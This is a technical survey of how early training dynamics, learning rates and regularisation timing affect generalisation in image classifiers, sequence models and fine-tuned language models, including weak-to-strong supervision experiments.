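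In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved that, for a broad range of datasets, if the starting weights are small enough, nearly all the units that stay active turn toward one of a few directions while the network's output is still tiny. The length of this phase is proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the scale of the starting weights, so reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Afterwards, a network with hundreds of units may use only one or two directions, like a much smaller network.

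In the analysis by Yeom and colleagues, the examples form two noisy clouds centred at s and −s. The units for one class first turn toward the average of that class's training examples, and the smaller the starting weights, the closer they get. The loss falls substantially only after this alignment. Yeom and colleagues argue that the units' directions hardly change while it falls, and their simulations support this.

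The problem is that the average of a limited training set doesn't point exactly along s. Suppose that it is 30 degrees off, that s has length 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A linear classifier at an angle θ to s then has an error of Φ(−2 cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network ends up within some angle of the training average, its error could be anywhere in these ranges:

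| Largest angle from the training average | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 15° | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| 30° | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With very strong feature learning (top row), the network copies the training average, including its mistakes, and can't reach the best direction. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. With weak feature learning (bottom row), the network could reach the best direction, but it could also end up far from it by fitting the noise in individual examples.

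The theorem adds the two effects to get an upper bound on the error. This bound doesn't determine a network's actual error, so the theorem shows how an intermediate optimum can arise but doesn't prove that one will. A simulation with 50 examples in 128 dimensions did produce the U-shaped error curve. The theory also assumes that training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of opposite classes in opposing ones, which is unlikely to hold for photographs.

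With enough data, the training average converges to s and the best starting scale, c, goes to zero, so the strongest early alignment generalises best. The benefit of strong early alignment therefore depends on how well the training data set its direction. The analysis suggests that the best c shrinks roughly as one over the square of the number of examples, and five-layer convolutional networks trained on the dog pictures roughly followed this rule.

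Alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which a network with small starting weights never reaches the minimum loss, even with infinitely many units and unlimited training time. A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and once all the units have turned toward the same few directions, none may have the boundary needed to fit the data. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks without nonlinear units. It gives conditions under which, with a small ridge penalty, stronger feature learning lowers the test error, and others under which learning no features does better.

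### Pulling a chain of blocks

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, use a mechanical model in which the gap between the network's output and the labels acts as a pulling force. They measure how well each layer separates the classes with the logarithm of the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. Each layer normally lowers this number, and the size of the drop shows how much that layer contributes to the separation.

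The model is a row of blocks joined by springs, with one end attached to a wall. A spring at the other end pulls the last block toward a target at distance y with a force

F = k(y − x_L)

where x_L is the position of the last block and k is the stiffness of the springs. The stretch of each spring represents one layer's share of the load. Friction under the blocks stands for the network's nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in training.

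In a chain of two blocks and three springs, with k = 1 and a total distance of 6, each spring stretches by 2 if there is no friction. If a block slides only when the net force on it exceeds 0.5, the springs stretch by 1.5, 2 and 2.5, because each block's friction absorbs part of the pull before it reaches the next spring. This corresponds to a network in which the layers near the output contribute the most. Shaking frees the blocks and evens out the stretch, but too much shaking can shift most of it to the springs that represent layers near the input.

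Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. They varied the nonlinearity of the units and changed the noise through the learning rate, batch size, dropout, or random errors in the data and labels. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally to separating the classes. In a convolutional network whose later layers did most of the separation, adding noise during training made the layers' contributions more equal and improved test accuracy.

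In the formula, the difference between neighbouring springs is the friction divided by k, so stiffer springs would spread the load more evenly. This could favour a strong pull, but the experiments varied noise and nonlinearity, not k. The link with accuracy is also only a correlation, and techniques such as dropout could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to how the layers share the load.

### Critical learning periods

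Work on the timing of early learning started from an analogy with animals. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damaged its sight in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for some number of epochs and on the clean ones for 160 more.

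If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high as without blur. Blurring the images for only 40 epochs did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, and little or no damage when it started late in training.

Other early disturbances had very different effects:

| Early disturbance | Lasting damage |
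|---|---|
| Blurred images, correct labels | Severe |
| Random noise in place of images | Milder |
| Images upside down, correct labels | Almost none |
| Clean images, class labels swapped around | Almost none |

The last row is the most informative for the hypothesis. Swapping the labels consistently, so that for example every cat is labelled "ship", pulls the network toward wrong answers for the whole early phase, but it still ended up about as accurate as a network that had the correct labels from the start. The networks with blurred images had correct labels throughout and ended up much worse. The networks mainly carried over the features in their inner layers from the early phase. Clean images with the wrong class names still teach useful features, and only the last layer has to change afterwards.

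The early phase mattered a great deal in these experiments, but a pull toward the correct labels was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. The comparison with random noise supports this. A network can't learn anything about real pictures from noise, yet noise did less damage than blurred pictures, from which a network learns to do without fine detail.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a cause of critical learning periods that requires neither nonlinear units nor a falling learning rate. They studied linear networks with two parallel pathways whose outputs are summed. In the smallest version, the output is (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)x, the target is x, and all four weights start at 0.1. When all the weights train together, both products grow from 0.01 to 0.5. If the b weights are frozen until the a pathway has fitted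 the target, the a product reaches 0.99 and the error falls to zero. The b weights then receive no gradient, even after they are unfrozen.

Freezing a pathway late has no such effect, because both pathways have already learned their share. In deeper networks, a pathway's growth depends more steeply on its current size, so an early lead matters more. Kleinman and colleagues also pre-trained networks on one task and then switched to another, and found that this did damage when features from the first task were enough to fit the training data of the second. This resembles the patch experiment of Li and colleagues, in which fitting the patch early left little gradient for learning the rest of the image.

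### Can a network recover?

Achille and colleagues used a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch, so a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs starts on clean ones at only about 5% of the original learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from blur in a ResNet-18, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to clean images. This removed most of the damage, and larger reset values worked better.

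Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, which seems to conflict with this. But their rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate in Pawlak's main experiment, so their networks may never have taken steps large enough to undo what they had learned. The damage is probably hard to reverse with small steps rather than permanent.

Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 clean, correctly labelled images before giving them all 50,000. This reduced final accuracy more than blurring the full set did, and the reduction grew with the time spent on the small subset. The early training moved the network strongly toward correct labels, but on too few images to teach it general features. Resetting the learning rate completely removed the loss in accuracy. The experiment is direct evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, although people would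 normally start with a far larger subset.

### Regularisation at the start only

Techniques that reduce overfitting, known as regularisation, have a critical period early in training. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly altered images) on or off partway through training. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, using either technique for only the first 100 epochs or so gave about the same test accuracy as using it throughout. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised a ResNet-18's test error from 5% to 7%.

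They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs at a time. Compared with no weight decay, test accuracy rose by 1.92 points when the window started at epoch 0, by 1.39 points at epoch 25 and by 0.24 points at epoch 50. Data augmentation helped about as much in the middle of training as at the start.

The final loss surface does not easily explain these results. A network that starts weight decay late finishes training on the same penalised loss function as one that used it throughout, but generalises worse. Its weights keep moving after weight decay starts, so it isn't simply stuck.

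Golatkar and colleagues suggest that weight decay works partly by keeping the weights short, which raises the effective learning rate. They define this rate as η divided by the squared length of the weights, so halving the length quadruples it. Its average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, compared with 0.85 for its average over the last 100. The experiments that applied weight decay during different windows of epochs are better evidence than these correlations. Applying it in epochs 0 to 50 gave the best accuracy, with a higher effective rate early on but a lower one for most of the run than applying it in later windows.

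This evidence supports taking large steps early in training, but not fitting the labels quickly. The data also matters in the early phase, since altered images help by showing the network more variety rather than by pulling it harder toward any label.

### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed how the early step size could shape the rest of a training run. In their model, sharpness rises from the start of training until steps along the sharpest direction are about to become unstable, which they call the break-even point. With full batches, this happens at a sharpness of 2/η, where η is the step size. Gradient noise lowers the limit. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20 with full batches, but it drops to 16 with batches of one image and a standard deviation of 8 in the curvature between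 images.

A larger learning rate therefore reaches the break-even point sooner and at a lower sharpness. After it, according to the model, training avoids regions where the sharpness or the gradient noise is higher than it was at that point. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measurements fitted this well:

| Learning rate | 2/η | Highest sharpness | Highest gradient variance in any direction |
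|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211.17 | 3.30 |

Both quantities peaked early, when the network had reached about 60% training accuracy. Gradient variance was also lower with larger learning rates in a DenseNet trained on ImageNet and in BERT, a language model, on a text-classification task. Lower variance makes each mini-batch gradient a better estimate of the full gradient, so a large early learning rate can make later optimisation easier.

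Cohen and colleagues later found that sharpness climbs again when the learning rate drops, which suggests that the early rate doesn't fix the curvature permanently. Jastrzębski and colleagues left the link to generalisation for future work.

Several of the same researchers tested that link in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They trained networks at rates 10 to 30 times below the best one, which raised the trace of the Fisher information early in training and lowered test accuracy by up to nine points. They then added a penalty that keeps the trace small:

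| Network and dataset | Best learning rate | Small rate | Small rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 49.87% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 79.66% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 56.73% |

The penalty closed the gap only if it started early in training. It also improved four out of five networks trained at the best rate.

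The Fisher information penalty depends on the network's own predictions and doesn't use the training labels, so it can't work by pulling the network harder toward the correct answers. When the training set contained wrong labels, the penalty slowed the learning of mislabelled examples more than that of clean ones. It helped by restraining early learning in a way that improved the ratio of the pull toward correct labels to the pull toward wrong ones.

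A high early peak in the Fisher information can accompany better or worse generalisation, depending on what caused it. Golatkar and colleagues found that a higher peak went with better test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92, across networks that differed in when weight decay was applied. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* found that a higher peak went with worse test accuracy across learning rates.

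### Finding the end of the critical period

If compute-heavy techniques help mostly at the start of training, dropping them later could save time. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) developed a method for choosing when to drop them during a single run. They track how far the network's full weight vector has rotated from its starting direction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle. They plot this distance against the epoch, scale both axes by their maximum, and fit a straight line to each window of five epochs. The critical period ends when the slope of the line falls below 45 degrees, roughly when the weights start rotating more slowly than their average for the run.

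To check the method, they trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with three altered copies of each image per epoch, then switched to one copy. They repeated this for each of the 200 possible switching epochs. Epoch 24 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and time, and the method picked the same epoch. This match is weaker evidence for the method because they had chosen the 45-degree threshold after their initial experiments. Three copies also give three times as many updates per epoch, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more variety from that of more training.

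In a ResNet-50, switching at the estimated end of the critical period cut training time on CIFAR-10 by 49% and lowered accuracy by 0.32 points. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it cut training time by 66% and raised accuracy by 1.02 points. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 2.36 points, so the extra copies were evidently still useful there after the estimated end of the critical period.

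## Evidence from sequence models and language models

Most of the experiments so far trained image classifiers from random starting weights. Language models usually train in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering questions helpfully. Because fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain a lot of knowledge, its early steps can damage that knowledge as well as teach the new task.

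### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested how the learning rate affects this damage. They fine-tuned four language models with one billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, using several constant learning rates for each model. Throughout each run they recorded the loss on the fine-tuning data and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense, which the fine-tuning data does not teach.

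Every run lowered the test scores. At any given fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. Comparing models at equal loss separates the effect of the rate from the effect of fitting more of the data. But this is the training loss, so the comparison doesn't show which rate gives the best performance on the new task. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest rate that does not harm that performance.

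They explain the losses by feature drift, meaning how far the model's internal features move away from those of the pretrained model. To measure it, they collect the activations of both models at one layer and find the k directions in which each set varies most. They then compute the average angle between the two sets of directions:

mean principal angle = (arccos σ₁ + … + arccos σ_k) / k

The σ values measure how well the two sets line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Suppose k = 2, and the pretrained model's activations lie mostly in a plane, while the fine-tuned model's lie in a plane tilted by 30 degrees. The planes share one line, so the σ values are 1 and 0.87, the angles are 0 and 30 degrees, and the mean angle is 15 degrees. In Gemma 3, this measure agreed almost perfectly with a second one based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features.

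At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates gave larger angles. Most of the difference appeared early in fine-tuning, while the loss was still similar across rates. Rofin and colleagues therefore measured loss and drift at points along each of the first 100 updates of OLMo 1. On average, each further part of a step reduced the loss by less, while the drift grew in proportion to the step's length. They conclude that long steps cause more drift for each unit of loss they remove.

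The argument seems to need steps that overshoot the minimum. Suppose the loss is ½d², where d is the weight's distance from the minimum, and d starts at 1. A step at learning rate η = 0.5 moves the weight by 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.125. A step at η = 1.5 crosses the minimum and leaves the same loss, but moves the weight by 1.5, three times as far. If neither rate overshoots, many short steps cover the same distance as a few long ones and end in the same place. Batches whose gradients point in different directions could also add drift, since a larger rate moves the weights further in response to each batch.

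Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in a diagonal linear network that started with features from one task and was then trained on another with partly different features. Large learning rates removed more of the features that only the first task needed, although every run fitted the second task almost perfectly. Large steps favour sparse solutions, which counted as an advantage in earlier experiments, but in fine-tuning this preference erases knowledge that the new data does not require.

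### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining can make this forgetting worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints trained on more text scored better on every task. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

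The effect did not appear in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, while scores on some other tasks fell.

To find the cause, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. Noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained. They measured the damage in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 25 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Suppose that short, medium and long pretraining lead to perplexities of 30, 25 and 23, and that noise adds 2, 4 and 8. The totals are 32, 29 and 31, so the medium run ends up best. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shape as noise,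 and at higher rates perplexity began to rise after less pretraining.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the sensitivity grows because the learning rate η falls during pretraining. Cohen and colleagues found that lowering η lets sharpness rise. The effect of a step depends on η multiplied by the curvature, so a sharper model reacts to a given fine-tuning rate as a flatter one reacts to a higher rate. When Rofin and colleagues held the fine-tuning rate fixed and started from later, sharper versions of a model, loss and drift along each step changed just as they had when the rate was raised.

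Computing the sharpness of a model with billions of weights is infeasible, so sharpness was estimated by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness. The most informative cases are Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting and feature drift after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

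This timing is good evidence for a link, but the one direct test did not confirm it. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one run and lowering it to zero over the second half of the other. The estimated sharpness was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

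In the small models of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet sensitivity still grew with the amount of pretraining text. The final rate therefore can't explain the difference between runs. The falling rate could still contribute, because a longer run spends more steps at low rates. With a cosine schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. Springer and colleagues give a different explanation, based on a linear model that learns features one after another during pretraining and becomes more sensitive as it does so.

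Some evidence from interventions supports the sharpness explanation. Rofin and colleagues cite work by Watts and colleagues (2026), who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining. In the image experiments, lowering the learning rate let a network trained at a large rate overtake the network it was compared with. In language models, lowering the rate may make the weights easier to damage later.

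### Sequences longer than those in training

A sequence model can also fail on inputs longer than its training examples, even if it predicts perfectly at the trained length. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, studied this in linear recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of all past inputs, and the weight on the input i steps back is

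M_i = W₃ W₁^i W₂

where W₂ writes inputs into the memory, W₁ updates the memory at each step and W₃ reads predictions from it. Training on short sequences fixes only the first few of these weights.

Suppose that training covers two inputs and that the best weights on them are 0.5 and 0.25. One network stores each input in a memory cell that halves its contents at every step. Another has two cells: the first keeps only the latest input, and the second multiplies its contents by 1.25 at every step. With suitable output weights, both fit the training data exactly:

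| Input | Weight in the first network | Weight in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 step back | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 steps back | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 5 steps back | 0.016 | 0.61 |
| 10 steps back | 0.0005 | 1.86 |
| 20 steps back | 0.0000005 | 17.3 |

On sequences of the trained length, the two networks give identical predictions, so they score the same on an ordinary test set. On longer sequences, the second network's predictions become extremely large.

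Kamber and Parhi gave their networks enough memory to hold every input in the training window, so all perfect solutions agree on that window. They trained the networks on 16,384 sequences from a simulated system, predicting 4, 8 or 16 steps, with full-batch gradient descent and the same starting weights at every learning rate. Each converged run reached the lowest possible training loss to within rounding error. They then tested the networks on 10,000-step sequences and compared them with the Kalman predictor, the best possible predictor for this system.

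The runs at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and performed close to the Kalman predictor. Every run that reached the edge failed on long sequences, where its error either settled above the best possible level or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger learning rates led to worse performance and to larger growth factors, like the 1.25 in the example, in the part of the memory that affects predictions.

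The solutions at the edge of stability were flatter than the others, so here the flatter solutions generalised worse. Kamber and Parhi suggest that the flattest solutions with a large growth factor are flatter than the flattest ones with a small factor. Training at a high learning rate can't settle in sharp solutions, so it would then rule out the small factors. They have not proved this, but they did prove that a solution with any given growth factor can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, so the factor alone does not determine sharpness.

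Kamber and Parhi contrast their result with *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which they read as showing that large learning rates help transformers on longer inputs. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA language models to determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, training on strings of 10 to 21 bits and testing on strings of 3 to 40. Models with 244 million to 64 billion weights all did almost perfectly on the trained lengths and badly on others. The same model, trained on the same data to about the same loss, could have very different accuracy on other lengths depending on the learning rate and batch size.

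In their summary, they state only that these settings have a large effect, so the case for large learning rates in particular rests mainly on Kamber and Parhi's reading. If that reading is right, the conflict may arise because the two kinds of network fail in different ways. Anil and colleagues found signs that transformers count the ones and learn which counts are even, instead of updating a running answer bit by bit. When they fixed the strings at 30 bits and trained only on those with 10 to 20 ones, accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. Counting is a shortcut, and large learning rates reduced reliance on some shortcuts in the image experiments of Barsbey and colleagues. The linear recurrent network has no such shortcut to avoid and fails because its memory grows.

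The studies also differ in much besides architecture. Kamber and Parhi used plain full-batch gradient descent from random weights, while Anil and colleagues used mini-batches, an adaptive optimiser and pretrained models. Nobody has yet compared the two architectures under matched conditions, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

### Analogies in small transformers

High learning rates can also hurt transformers. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on made-up facts about two groups of entities. Pairs of entities within each group have labelled relations, and both groups have the same pattern of relations. In an analogy question, the model must find the member of the second group that plays the same role as a given member of the first, as the proton in an atom corresponds to the sun in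 the solar system. In a second kind of question, the model must combine two known facts, such as who someone's father is and who his mother is, to identify that person's grandmother.

The models first fitted the training facts, then learned to chain them, and later learned the analogies. When the learning rate was too high, they struggled with chaining and did not reliably learn analogies. Smaller rates let them fit the facts first and generalise afterwards. This resembles the CIFAR-10 sweep of Ahmed and colleagues, where training was unstable at the highest rate. The result is weak evidence about large rates that still allow a good fit. Which rates are too high also depends on the model. Deeper transformers did badly at the default rate of 0.0001, but some reached high accuracy after Minegishi and colleagues tuned the rate.

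Stopping training too early or too late can leave a model without the analogies. Models usually learn them last, so a run that stops once the training facts are fitted would miss them. But with 1,000 kinds of relation, a model learned the analogies and then gradually lost them as it continued to fit the training data. At the same time, the two groups lost their matching geometry in the model's internal features.

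### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The classic case for early stopping involves random wrong labels. Labels from a weaker model have errors that are harder to handle, because the model tends to make the same mistake on similar examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied training on such labels as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels.

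The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. Models from the GPT-4 family nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, models usually recovered only about 10%.

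When the large model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. It was therefore learning the supervisor's systematic errors, which carry over from one example to the next, rather than memorising individual examples on repeated passes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weakly labelled data, a model that fit the labels perfectly would copy the supervisor and recover none of the performance gap between them.

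"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested how much early stopping could help by stopping training when accuracy on correct labels was highest, using labels a real supervisor would not have. Compared with training to the end, this recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 points more on language tasks. On language tasks it also beat stopping by the weak labels by 10 points. Weak validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so they are of little use for detecting when the model starts copying those errors. Picking the best of many noisy scores slightly overstates these gains.

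An extra loss term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions worked better than any stopping rule usable in practice. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method resembles the early-learning regularisation of Liu, Razavian and colleagues in that both protect what the network already predicts, though in the large model most of that knowledge comes from pretraining.

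Overfitting to weak labels also appeared in later work on mathematics problems. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes that removing examples with wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the strong model does poorly on hard ones. Its method improves the labels and the questions together, and on some models it recovered the whole gap.

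### When early stopping provably works

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved that stopping training early can separate the weak model's correct labels from its wrong ones. Each input has random noise and two features, which can be both easy, both hard or one of each. A hard feature can point in either of two opposite directions and still indicate the same class, as a dog's tail might point left or right. The weak model is linear, so the two directions cancel and it can only guess on examples with only hard features. The strong model is a two-layer ReLU network that can learn both directions.

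The simulation uses 40% easy, 30% mixed and 30% hard examples. The weak model labels nearly all the easy and mixed examples correctly and half of the hard ones, so its labels are 85% correct in theory, and they were 85.1% correct in the simulation. The mixed examples contain both the easy and the hard feature. The weak model labels them correctly using the easy feature, and the strong model can learn from those labels what the hard feature means. Out of 100 examples, about 45 have the hard feature with a correct label and about 15 have it with a wrong one, so the feature's early pull is toward the right class by about three to one.

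According to the theorem, there is then a time at which the strong model gives the true class of every training example. It fits every correct weak label and none of the wrong ones, and its error on new examples is close to zero. The upper limit on this stopping time is proportional to 1/η, so a smaller learning rate only lengthens the wait. The result holds with high probability under several assumptions:

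- The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.
- Easy features are stronger or more frequent than hard ones, and mixed examples are common compared with purely hard ones.
- The strong model's starting weights and learning rate are very small, and only its first layer trains.
- The weak labels are plentiful enough for the features to outweigh the noise in the inputs.

Their simulation violates some of these conditions, since it uses up to 20,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions and mixed examples are no more common than hard ones. It still shows the predicted pattern, so the effect probably holds under weaker conditions than the proof assumes.

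After the early phase, the simulated strong model's accuracy fell to about the weak model's or below. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove it. As with random wrong labels, the gradients of the well-fitted examples shrink. Most of the remaining gradient on the hard feature then comes from purely hard examples, half of which are mislabelled.

Early stopping was not always necessary. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the strong model fitted them all and did no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, it fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still did better than its supervisor. Further training ruined a nearly perfect model only with 20,000 examples. On a modified version of MNIST, the average gain over the supervisor rose to 2.4 points at 1,000 examples and fell to 0.7 at 2,500. These results varied by one to four points between runs, so they only weakly support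 the pattern.

In other theories too, the need for early stopping depends on the setting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes cases in which the weak labels are barely better than guesses. The strong model can imitate them perfectly and still generalise, because the many labels together contain enough signal. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. The student could outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small and the student's penalty was suitable. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, so this result suggests that stopping early helps most when the supervisor has overfitted.

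Medvedev and colleagues (2025) reached a different answer for a student network much wider than its teacher. According to Moniri and Hassani, the teacher in that analysis is already as well trained as possible, and early stopping is essential. The student learns from the whole distribution of weakly labelled inputs instead of a finite sample, so training it to completion must make it copy the teacher.

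### Pretraining on text that the model sees once

In language-model pretraining, unlike in these fine-tuning experiments, the model usually sees each piece of text only once, and its training error never gets near zero. If a sentence could continue with any of four equally likely tokens, even a perfect model is wrong three times out of four, and its average loss on that token is log 4, or about 1.39. So the model never reaches interpolation, which much of the theory treats as the end of training.

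In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch measures how well the model predicts data it has not trained on, except where text is duplicated. The sum of these losses is therefore close to the quantity in Lyle and colleagues' theory. A model that learns quickly in pretraining predicts unseen text well almost by definition, although Lotfi and colleagues' objection to counting the earliest losses still applies.

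Some mechanisms from the image experiments should matter less here. Memorising one batch gives a model little help with the next, so there is less reason to stop training early to keep it from fitting accidental errors. Consistent with this, the base models that Springer and colleagues tested kept improving throughout pretraining. But a model can still learn a misleading pattern in a single pass if the pattern recurs across batches, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did with their supervisors' errors.

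Adaptive optimisers make learning rates harder to compare. Adam and its relatives divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent at η = 0.01 moves them by 0.1 and 0.001, while Adam at η = 0.001 moves both by about 0.001. SmolLM3's peak rate of 0.0002 therefore can't be compared with the rate of 0.1 common for image classifiers trained with SGD.

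Rescaling gradients also changes the stability limit. If the curvature along a weight is 100, plain gradient descent becomes unstable above a learning rate of η = 0.02. If the optimiser divides that weight's gradient by 10, the limit rises to 0.2, so ordinary sharpness can be well above 2/η without instability. Galli and colleagues' warning about overly large steps, and most other results on the edge of stability, come from training without this rescaling.

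Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has definitively shown that language models train at the edge of stability, given their adaptive optimisers, mini-batches and single pass through the data. They cite three studies in which lowering the learning rate during pretraining led to sharper regions of the loss. A fourth study found that storing the weights at lower precision harmed the models more after the learning rate had fallen, which also suggests greater sharpness.
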